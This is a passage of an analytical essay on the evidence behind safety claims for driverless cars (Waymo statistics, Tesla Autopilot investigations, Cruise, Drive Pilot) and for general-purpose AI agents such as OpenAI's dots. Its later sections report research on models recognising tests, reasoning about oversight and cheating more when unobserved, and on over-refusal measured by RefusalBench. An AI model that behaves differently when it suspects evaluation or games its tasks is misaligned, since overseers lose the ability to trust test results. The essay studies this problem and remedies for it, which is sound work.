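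Nobody tries to test every combination of attribute values. Developers assume that most attributes act separately or in small groups. Ten attributes with four values each have only 720 pairs of values, and a test programme can cover all of them. Testing every pair would catch a problem with wet surfaces in low sun, but it could miss one that also requires worn lane markings. The assumption that such three-way problems are rare has to come from engineering knowledge, because the mileage can't establish it.

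### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo publishes the largest body of evidence on driverless cars. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers surface streets and counts crashes regardless of fault.

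| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer | 77% to 85% fewer |

The intervals are calculated from the crash counts that Waymo's figures imply, with the standard Poisson method for rare events and the benchmark treated as exact. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because it is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate. The rate of a fourth outcome, airbag deployment in the Waymo car itself, was also 95% lower.

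Waymo has now driven almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. But their figure applies only if there are no deaths over those miles, and it uses a national fatality rate for all roads. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistical test of fatal crashes.

*Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the human benchmark for where the cars drive, because a taxi fleet spends more time in busy districts than the average driver does. It divides each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres, calculates the human crash rate in each cell, and averages those rates in proportion to Waymo's mileage. Suppose people crash four times per million miles downtown and once per million miles in the suburbs, and drive 20% of their miles downtown. Their average is 1.6 crashes per million miles. If the taxis drive 60% of their miles downtown, the adjusted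 benchmark is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8.

This adjustment uses the density ratio, with human driving as the old mix and Waymo's as the new one. It also fails where the old mix has no data, so Chen and colleagues had to drop cells with no recorded human mileage, although these accounted for only about 0.01% of Waymo's miles.

The adjustment raised the San Francisco benchmark by 10% to 47%, depending on the severity of the crash, which makes Waymo look better. The adjustment can also lower the benchmark. Scanlon and colleagues report that Waymo's early test areas in San Francisco had a lower human crash rate than the county as a whole. After the commercial launch, the baseline for its driving was over 30% higher than the county's. An unadjusted comparison would therefore have overstated the cars' safety relative to human drivers at first and understated it later.

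The Waymo and human data still differ in some ways. The human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for time of day in the same way, and the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. The benchmark's injury figures also include a national 32% correction for unreported crashes, but underreporting may differ between cities. Since Waymo's own staff developed the method, an independent check is valuable. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) provides one from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. IIHS researchers judged which crashes from 2021 to 2024 a person would normally have reported to the police.

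Over about 50 million driverless miles, they found 68% fewer such crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and the rate in Austin was 4% higher, though the sample there was small. The two sets of figures measure different outcomes over different periods, but both show that Waymo's cars injure people much less often than human drivers do. IIHS could not make the same comparison for other companies because they don't have to publish their mileage.

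### A new city, a freeway or snow

A clean record in one city may prove little. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, a 100% reduction from the human benchmark of 0.22 per million miles. But that record covers only 8.6 million miles, for which the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.35 crashes per million miles, so the car's true rate could still be worse than the average driver's. Atlanta's injury figures are more informative, at 0.81 per million miles against a benchmark of 6.44.

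Waymo's injury rate is well below the benchmark in all five areas, by 65% in Los Angeles and up to 90% in San Francisco. This is some reason to expect a good result in a sixth. Waymo didn't choose its cities at random, but even if it had, five successes in five trials would be consistent with failure in up to 45% of cities, at 95% confidence. The approximation 3/n is too rough for so few trials, so this figure comes from solving the exact equation, (1 − p)⁵ = 0.05, for the failure rate p.

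Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, presents a model for insurers who have to set a price before a fleet arrives. It measures how similar cities are by comparing their road layouts, pedestrian numbers, land use and past crashes, and gives more weight to experience from similar cities. Jang fitted it to 648 Waymo crashes in four cities and predicted crash rates for three others before any local driving.

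| City | Most similar Waymo city | 95% interval, crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Miami | San Francisco | 0.05 to 11.3 |
| Boston | San Francisco | 0.14 to 8.3 |
| Denver | Austin | 0.20 to 3.9 |

For Miami, the top of the interval is about 250 times the bottom. Even these intervals may be too narrow. The estimated rate in Austin was 10.15 crashes per million miles, far above the range predicted for Denver, which is similar to Austin by the model's measure. Denver has the narrowest interval, even though its winters are snowy and the model's weather variables cover only rain and fog. Jang estimates that it would take about twelve cities to show reliably that the learned measure of similarity improves on a simpler one.

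The density-ratio bound gives no limit for snow. Waymo notes that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its own record nor the human benchmark includes any. An engineer may have good reasons to expect the cars to cope with snow, such as tests on snowy tracks, but the 271 million miles are not evidence that they will.

The comparison also excludes freeways, because Waymo has driven only limited distances on them. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, provides human crash rates for a future comparison. Until Waymo has driven enough freeway miles, its low injury rate on surface streets can't be assumed to hold on freeways, where cars travel much faster.

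### Koopman's argument about rare surprises

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a principal contributor to UL 4600, argues that rare surprises account for most of the risk left after developers fix the common hazards. Each kind of surprise may be so unlikely that most fleets never encounter it, but there may be a great many kinds.

Two hypothetical cars each meet ten surprises per million miles, and one surprise in a hundred causes a serious injury, so both have a serious-injury rate of 0.1 per million miles. The first car meets ten kinds of surprise, each occurring once per million miles. After ten million miles, its developer has probably seen all ten and can fix them. The second car meets 10,000 kinds, each occurring once per billion miles. After 271 million miles, its developer has seen only about 24% of them, so about 76% of the risk remains even if every fix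 works perfectly.

The two cars have the same injury rate at the start, so a developer can't tell them apart by counting crashes. It could instead track how often its cars meet a new kind of surprise. If most surprises are still of a new kind after hundreds of millions of miles, the car is probably of the second type.

Koopman's argument doesn't undermine a crash rate that a fleet has already measured, because Waymo's figures for 271 million miles, for example, include any rare surprises that led to crashes. The argument is much stronger against the assumption that a developer can make a car safe before launch by finding and fixing problems. It also weakens predictions about a new city, which may have surprises of its own. The rule of three assumes independent trials, but a surprise such as a citywide power cut can affect every car in a fleet at once.

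### Scenario tests and staged expansion

One reply is that developers can create rare events instead of waiting for them. Suppose a child on a scooter rides out from between parked vans once per ten million miles. A fleet would have to drive three billion miles to encounter this 300 times, but a simulator can run 300 versions in an afternoon. If the car avoids a collision in all of them, the rule of three limits its failure rate in that scenario to 1%. Multiplying that rate by the scenario's frequency gives at most one such collision per billion miles.

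*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes more than 13,000 scenarios for the ODD in San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo compares its software with a model of a sober driver who is watching the danger, a stricter standard than the average motorist. The software met the criteria for both collisions and serious injuries. The tests can also reveal changes between releases that would take years to appear in crash statistics. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new release scored worse than the previous one, though it still passed. The engineers traced the lower score to the car braking earlier and harder, whereas the old release had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian.

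Scenario tests answer Koopman's objection only for surprises that somebody has thought of, and only if the simulator is realistic. The 300 scooter runs also have to resemble the ways children really ride. Reconstructed human crashes show where people fail, but a driverless car may be confused by something that people handle so easily that it never appears in a crash database, such as a lorry loaded with traffic lights.

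Staged expansion limits how many people are exposed to the surprises that remain. A developer opens a small part of the intended ODD, collects evidence there and then adds a little more. According to IIHS, Waymo launched its public service in Phoenix in 2020, added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and started on a small scale in Austin in 2024. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company sets human benchmarks for each ODD and compares its predicted collisions with them. In June 2025, Waymo had driven too little in Atlanta to make a comparison, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). A year later, it could report a clear reduction in injuries there.

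In the rain example, the developer could start with 1% of the miles in rain. Even if the injury rate in rain were 100 times the dry limit of one per million miles, the overall rate would be 0.99 + 1.00 = 1.99 per million. After ten million miles without an injury, 100,000 of them in rain, the limit for rain would be 30 per million. Raising the share of rain from 1% to 3% would then give a density ratio of 3 for rain, which is large but finite.

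The first step into a new domain, such as rain, is always the hardest to justify, because there is no evidence yet from public use in that domain. Simulation, track tests and a safety driver can reduce the danger, but someone has to decide to start without that evidence. The early miles then strongly affect the estimated crash rate. In Jang's model, three crashes in the first million miles in Miami, instead of none, would raise the estimate sevenfold.

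## Has the boundary held on public roads?

Waymo's mileage figures measure how often its cars crash. Investigations, recalls and lawsuits show in detail how particular systems failed, but they can't give a failure rate, because investigators examine failed trips and seldom know how many trips the system completed without failing.

### A limit that existed mostly in the manual

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. On 7 May 2016, a Model S travelling at 74 mph on Autopilot hit the side of a lorry turning left across US-27A, a highway near Williston, Florida. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died.

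The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents and makes recommendations but cannot regulate, as PBS notes. Its *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) found no sign that Autopilot had recognised the lorry. Tesla had not designed it to do so, and Level 2 systems of the time could not reliably respond to crossing traffic, so Autopilot needed roads that other vehicles don't cross.

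Tesla enforced some of its conditions through software and left others to the driver.

| Condition | How Tesla applied it in the 2016 crash car |
|---|---|
| Driver's seat belt fastened | Autopilot would not start without it |
| Visible lane markings | Automatic steering would not start without them |
| Known speed limit | Otherwise the cruising speed could not exceed 45 mph |
| Hands on the wheel | Above 45 mph, a first warning after 1 to 5 minutes |
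| Limited-access road | Instruction in the manual |
| No city streets, cyclists or pedestrians | Instruction in the manual |

The car could check the type of road, because it classified roads using satellite positioning and map data. It classed US-27A as a "preferred roadway" and would have allowed up to 90 mph there, although vehicles can turn across that road. Tesla had not programmed the car to respond when a road failed to meet the manual's condition on road type. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

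The manual was also inconsistent about where drivers could use automatic steering. One passage limited it to "highways and limited-access roads", while another specified freeways and highways with entry and exit ramps. US-27A is a highway without such ramps, so it fits only the first description, and careful readers could have disagreed about whether the driver was inside the ODD.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, and that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the driver stay inattentive for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla advised against. In September 2017, it recommended that makers of Level 2 systems restrict their use to the conditions they were designed for, and that NHTSA, the federal safety regulator, develop a way to verify this. NHTSA's investigation of the crash had ended that January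 without finding a defect.

Tesla shortened the time before warnings, but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. In March 2019, a very similar fatal crash happened in Delray Beach, Florida.

### Does a Level 2 system have a boundary at all?

Tesla told the NTSB that ODD limits "are not applicable" at Level 2 "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment", according to the NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021). This argument has some merit, because SAE International leaves the driver to decide when to switch on a Level 2 feature, and a driver can see hazards that no map shows, such as a flooded lane or new roadworks. Fortune (2017) reported that, after the Williston findings, Tesla also promised to remain "extremely clear" that drivers must stay attentive.

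But Tesla's argument only addresses who checks the boundary. SAE International still gives every Level 2 feature a limited ODD, and a driver can't judge whether a road is suitable without knowing what the designers assumed about it. The argument also relies on drivers to keep watching, which the NTSB says people do poorly when a system works well for long periods.

NHTSA told the NTSB that it had no plans for a verification method and would use its enforcement powers if a system failed to perform as designed. That criterion would not cover the main problem at Williston, where Autopilot performed as designed on a road Tesla had not intended it for.

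### What 467 crashes can and cannot show

NHTSA later examined 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. It set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation that April, divides the rest into three groups.

| What happened | Crashes |
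|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to avoid, or to hit less hard | 211 |
| The car left the road after the driver unintentionally switched off automatic steering | 111 |
| The car left the road in slippery conditions, such as rain | 145 |

NHTSA describes the slippery-road crashes, which make up 31% of the 467, as use outside Tesla's recommendations. None of them was fatal. A copy of NHTSA's fuller findings, posted on autoevolution, places all 13 fatal crashes and 14 deaths in the frontal group. An automatic cut-off in the wet would therefore have prevented none of those deaths. A restriction by type of road might have prevented some of them, if they happened on roads like US-27A.

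The 31% alone does not measure how dangerous slippery roads are for Autopilot, because that also depends on the share of Autopilot miles driven on them. The crash rate on slippery roads would be the same as elsewhere if they accounted for 31% of the miles, but between eight and nine times as high if they accounted for 5%. The NTSB had listed the lack of such exposure data among its safety concerns in 2017.

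NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's weak checks on its use, combined with capabilities that encouraged overconfidence, led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars with the system in the United States. Tesla accepted in its filing that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update to improve warnings and make it clearer to drivers which mode was on. By January 2026, Tesla had updated 98.8% of the cars, based on the counts in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

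A high completion rate doesn't show that a remedy works. On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened another into the recall, citing 20 crashes in updated cars. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. When NHTSA's testers covered the cabin camera, they found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). The new investigation also covers use in environments for which Tesla did not design the system, the problem the NTSB had raised nearly seven years earlier.

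In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) upgraded another inquiry, into whether Tesla's driver-assistance software detects when its view has deteriorated and warns the driver. The agency is also analysing six more incidents that may be related. The inquiry covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek, and is one step short of a forced recall.

### The verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove an Autopilot-equipped Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while reaching for a dropped phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The road had an intersection, so, like the one at Williston, it was not a limited-access road.

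In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee primarily responsible but also held Tesla liable. The jury ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*. In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal is pending before the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit.

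Tesla says a carmaker should not have to pay for a driver's negligence. Its supporters have attacked different parts of the verdict. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that there is no legal basis for punishing the company when the driver was mostly to blame (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects to any legal duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. Those features might include an automatic restriction by type of road. The plaintiffs' lawyer blames Tesla for misrepresenting what Autopilot could do.

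If the verdict stands, a manufacturer that states its system's limits only in the manual may have to pay part of the damages when a driver ignores them. That would be a strong incentive to enforce an ODD. But the jury decided on damages for one crash and didn't specify which limits a car must enforce or how.

### Drive Pilot, a boundary that few owners could use

Mercedes-Benz enforced its limits much more tightly with Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that reached American buyers in late 2023. Drivers could take their eyes off the road only in highway traffic jams, at up to 40 mph. Particle.news' *Mercedes-Benz Pauses Level 3 Drive Pilot, Refocuses on City-Capable Level 2 Assist* lists the other conditions: mapped highways in places such as Germany, California or Nevada, daylight, clear weather, readable lane lines and often a vehicle ahead. Mercedes-Benz later raised the top speed in Germany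 to 95 km/h.

Safe Self Drive, a website about such systems, says the product was hard to justify commercially partly because a manufacturer takes on more liability at Level 3. It also reports that the car would come to a controlled stop with its hazard lights flashing if the driver did not respond to a request to take over.

Every condition in a list joined by "and" reduces the time for which a feature is available. Suppose, with invented figures, that an owner spends 40% of driving time on mapped motorways, 70% in daylight, 85% in dry weather and 10% in slow traffic, and that these are independent. The system is then available for

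0.40 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.10 = 2.4% of driving time.

Someone who drives 300 hours a year could use Level 3 automation for about seven of them. S&P Global (2026) puts the price in Germany at €6,000 to €7,000 and reports that limited usefulness and regular deactivation disappointed customers. At €6,000 spread over five years, this driver would pay almost €170 per hour of automated driving.

Narrow availability also slows evidence collection. Ten thousand such cars would drive about 71,000 hours a year under the system's control. By the rule of three, they would need about 420 years without a death to support a claim of at most one death per ten million hours. A good record for Drive Pilot would therefore be weak evidence about fatal crashes, however well its boundary held.

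In January 2026, Mercedes-Benz paused its Level 3 system and left it out of the revised S-Class. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the decision to costs, limited usability and changes among suppliers. BMW is dropping its own Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series because of insufficient demand, according to its head of development, and Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes-Benz is still working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph. In the meantime, American S-Class buyers get an advanced Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise again.

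### Cruise and the pedestrian under the car

The worst known robotaxi crash in San Francisco happened inside the taxi's ODD. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then pulled forward to get out of traffic, dragging the pedestrian, who survived with serious injuries.

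Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the taxi's software had failed to locate the pedestrian, misjudged which part of the car had made contact, and miscalculated the car's own position. The taxi therefore kept moving instead of making an emergency stop.

A different ODD would not have helped much. Cruise couldn't exclude pedestrians from a city taxi service, and a person under the car is not a condition the car drives into, as fog is. The car's behaviour was wrong, because pulling out of traffic, usually a sensible fallback, caused further injury here. The evidence was probably thin as well, since a safety case would have needed tests in which the software lost track of someone the car had just hit.

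Cruise's recall of 7 November 2023 addressed this behaviour. In the recall notice, as quoted by NHTSA, Cruise said its collision-detection software could make a car try to pull over when it should stay where it was. NHTSA has since closed its investigation into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians.

On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, stating in part that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise then commissioned an outside law firm to review its dealings with regulators. According to Koopman (2024), much of the firm's report concerns who knew what and who told whom. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that the chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and the company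 laid off 24% of its staff. Regulators who rely on reports from vehicles in service need the company to report fully, which a well-drawn ODD can't ensure.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for one. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a defect in which cars that had stopped or were stopping would drive on while the bus was still signalling.

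The recall, filed on 10 December 2025, covered 3,067 vehicles. It applied to software released on or after 20 August and before 5 November, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. These dates suggest that an update introduced the fault. If so, miles driven on earlier releases were poor evidence of how the new one would behave around a school bus.

Waymo updated its cars on 17 November and said that they now performed better than human drivers around stopped school buses. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reported that the district knew of 20 illegal passes in the school year by early January 2026. The NTSB is investigating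 the Austin incidents, including two that happened after the recall, on 12 and 14 January 2026.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers could be true despite the later incidents. If the updated software illegally passed 1% of stopped buses and human drivers passed 2%, a fleet that met 1,000 stopped buses a month would still pass 10 illegally, while human drivers would pass 20. The parents in Austin may care more about the number of illegal passes than about the comparison.

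School buses are a normal part of the streets where Waymo operates, so the ODD wasn't obviously incomplete. The cars behaved wrongly inside it, and the evidence for the first fix was too weak. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reported that Waymo pointed to its low rate of injury crashes with pedestrians when it announced the recall. Waymo's crash statistics would not have revealed this serious defect, because a car that passes a bus illegally without hitting anyone does not raise the injury rate.

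### Who chooses the domain?

The Austin district had proposed a narrower ODD, asking Waymo to stop operating around schools when children were arriving and leaving. This limit would be easy to specify because it depends only on location and time, but the choice to adopt it was Waymo's. Waymo declined, and its statement did not explain why, according to CBT News.

Makers have reasons to want this freedom. They know their systems' weaknesses better than outsiders do, and software can improve faster than regulators can revise a list of conditions. In June 2025, for instance, Mercedes-Benz USA (2025) released an update that let Drive Pilot work in more situations, including certain construction zones. Exclusions can also create risks. If a Level 3 car leaves its ODD every few minutes, its driver has to take over just as often, and a taxi that can't enter a street may leave its passenger to walk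 along a busy road.

The same freedom lets a maker choose a different domain for each purpose. It can set a narrow one for a safety claim, as Mercedes-Benz did to make Level 3 feasible, or a loose one in a manual, and then suggest a wider one in its advertising. In 2021 the NTSB complained that Tesla had released a test version of its Level 2 system described as having full self-driving capability, with a disclaimer that drivers had to supervise it. NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. A buyer who has seen the advertisement but not the manual will probably use the system in the wider domain.

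A maker's freedom to set the boundary is least troubling where it has to justify its choice to an authority and accept liability for what happens inside the boundary. The current American arrangement often rewards makers for avoiding these obligations. A maker that offers a Level 3 system takes on liability and has to restrict the feature to conditions it can handle, whereas a maker that offers a Level 2 system can provide automated steering on far more roads and hold the driver responsible, subject to whatever the appeal court decides in *Benavides*. Mercedes-Benz's move from a Level 3 system for traffic jams to a Level 2 system that works in cities fits this pattern, although cost and weak demand also explain it. NHTSA could reduce the advantage of Level 2 by checking that these systems stay within the conditions they were designed for, a step that the NTSB still lists in its *Investigative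 Outcomes and Recommendations*.

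## Why does a general-purpose model lack such a domain?

Drive Pilot's conditions fit into one sentence because the system performed one task. Nobody could write such a sentence for dots, the personal agents that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "built to handle everything". A dot can browse the web, send emails and buy things, depending on which accounts its user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Subscribers paying $20 a month have been able to get one since 2 December 2026, including in the EU.

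A safety claim about a dot would need the same four parts as the claim about the motorway feature.

| Part of the claim | Motorway feature | Dot |
|---|---|---|
| Description of D | Six attributes, each with a limit | No agreed attributes for requests, web pages and files |
| Evidence about risk inside D | Driving in the conditions that D lists | Tests of expected tasks, though users choose the real ones later |
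| Detection of an exit | A sensor or map for most attributes | A request outside D may look like one inside it |
| Safe response | Hand over to the driver, or stop | Stopping halfway through a task can do harm |

### Which attributes would describe a request?

Engineers can write an ODD for a camera system because a few physical attributes, such as rain and the height of the sun, account for much of what makes an image hard to interpret. Nobody has an equally short list of attributes for text. The number of possible inputs doesn't explain this difference, since a small colour image can take far more forms than a short email.

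Suppose OpenAI excluded medical matters from a dot's domain, and a user asked the dot to plan dinner for a guest with diabetes. Two careful readers could disagree about whether the request is a medical matter, so the description of the domain fails the first requirement of a bounded claim.

*AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) traces the difficulty to the standards. Conventional risk management assumes a specific intended use and identifies what could go wrong in it, but a general-purpose model has either no intended use or a very general one. The model should meet different requirements when it gives medical advice than when it runs a job interview.

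A dot's actions are easier to describe than the requests it receives. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users define what a dot may do on its own, and lists custom rules and a separate check before the dot acts. A rule such as "spend at most €50 without asking me" is objectively measurable, and ordinary software could enforce it. But such a rule is like a car's speed limit, which is only one attribute of an ODD. A spending limit would not stop a dot from sending an email that costs nothing but reveals someone's illness to their employer.

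### Tasks that users choose after release

OpenAI first offered dots only to subscribers on a more expensive plan. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was partly to learn how people would use them. That is a sensible way to launch a product, but a developer needs to know this before testing a system across its domain.

OpenAI's LifeVal evaluation measures how well agents perform everyday tasks such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives broader examples of what a dot might do, such as look for a flat, rearrange volunteers' shifts or find customers for a small business. A good score on ordering groceries is weak evidence of how well a dot would look for a flat, where it may have to judge whether an advert is a fraud. If the tests include no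 task of that kind, the density ratio for it is infinite, as it was for snow in Waymo's record.

The system itself also changes. In November 2026, OpenAI began sending a dot's tasks to different underlying models to save computing power, and it released two more models the same month. EASA avoids this problem by requiring developers to freeze a model before approval.

An authority would also have to decide what r measures. For cars, it can be injuries per million hours. A dot can lose money, leak a secret, insult a customer or miss a hospital appointment, and these harms have no common unit.

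### Requests that look ordinary

A user tells a dot to move Thursday's appointment to next week. Little can go wrong if the appointment is a haircut, but the delay could be dangerous if it is a dialysis session. The request is worded the same in both cases, and a statistical monitor would flag neither as unusual. The dot would have to find out what the appointment is for, but the calendar entry may give only a time and a surname.

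In practice, a model's refusals often mark the edge of what its developer permits. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biological research prompts, shows that counting refusals measures that edge poorly. It uses Youden's J, the share of dangerous requests a model refuses minus the share of legitimate requests it refuses. A model that refuses 60% of both kinds scores 0. One that refuses 50% of the dangerous requests and 10% of the legitimate ones scores 0.4, although it refuses less often.

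Real models differ in this way. Grok 4.20 had a better J than Claude Opus 4.7 while refusing about half as often. Kimi K2.6 refused more than any other model in the comparison, but its J was close to zero, so whatever boundary it had was almost unrelated to danger.

### When stopping does harm

Refusing a task at the start usually leaves things as they were, but even that isn't always safe. Someone asking about a child who has swallowed too much of a medicine needs an answer, or at least the number of a poison centre.

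Stopping in the middle of a task is riskier. One of OpenAI's examples is a dot that notices a higher internet bill and looks for a better deal. Suppose the user lets it switch providers, and it cancels the old contract before it reaches a form it can't complete. If it stops there, the household loses its connection. If it stops while rearranging volunteers' shifts, only half of them have the new schedule. A car that has stopped on the hard shoulder is in a stable state, but a dot's stable state depends on the task, and somebody has to work it out before the task begins.

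The dot can also ask its user, which resembles the handover in a Level 3 car. The dot has more time for this, because an unsent email can wait until morning, while a car in fog has only seconds. OpenAI already requires the user's approval for some purchases and refunds. But a person who has approved 200 harmless requests may not read the next one closely, which is the same weakness that the NTSB found in drivers.

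### A model that recognises the test

Rain does not change because a system is being tested, but a language model can often distinguish a test from real use and may behave differently in the two.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 in real conversations and in several kinds of test, including coding problems, mathematics questions and situations that tempt a model to scheme. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then classified each transcript. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of test as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

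The team also looked for "metagaming", in which the model reasons about how it is being overseen. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of the tests for scheming and for cheating on tasks.

The separation is less clean in a more varied collection. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest, so the problem is probably growing.

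Recognising a test matters for a safety claim only if it changes what the model does. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that it can. The task was a trap in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could reach its goal by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an extra line at the start said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it.

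A developer who used only the labelled version would report about one-fifth of the rate found with the unlabelled version. The result comes from a single environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. The unlabelled version was also an artificial task, so its 34% rate isn't an estimate of cheating in real use.

Anthropic has larger but less direct evidence. It used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, on transcripts from its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge model classified 43% of them as cases where Mythos treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. For three earlier models, the figure was 32% to 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without such an estimate,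 readers can't correct the audit results.

Other findings point the other way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise did. It also reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models still put the probability of a test at 15% to 55% when their instructions said they were talking to real users. A model that always suspects a test may behave more consistently than one that can tell tests from real use, but a safety claim should not depend on the model staying suspicious.

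The density-ratio bound assumes that a system has the same failure rate in a given condition during testing and in use. If "not a test" is itself a condition that affects the model, and the model detects every test, then no number of tests of the same kind will sample that condition.

Car regulators have faced a similar problem. In 2015, American authorities revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software deliberately, but a language model can learn in training to recognise a test and behave differently during it without anyone intending this, so an authority can't rely on finding code written for that purpose.

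Williams and colleagues offer a partial remedy by building tests from past conversations. They remove the last reply and have the new model write another. The classifier labels these replays as tests about as rarely as it does real conversations. Agents are harder to test this way because the replay also needs a simulated version of every website and file the agent touches. For OpenAI's internal coding work, the team gave its simulator the original codebase, past tool results and other aids. A GPT-5.4 judge then mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. A dot deals with shops, landlords and other people's inboxes, and OpenAI has no copy of those to replay.

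### Are roads any different?

Roads are open-ended too, as the lorry loaded with traffic lights showed, yet regulators certify driverless cars. A defender of general-purpose models could therefore argue that a dot's domain differs from a driverless taxi's only in being larger and vaguer.

The replay experiments give this argument some support, because they suggest that people use chatbots in fairly predictable ways. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and predicted how often each new model would misbehave in 20 ways, such as deceiving users about its use of tools. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

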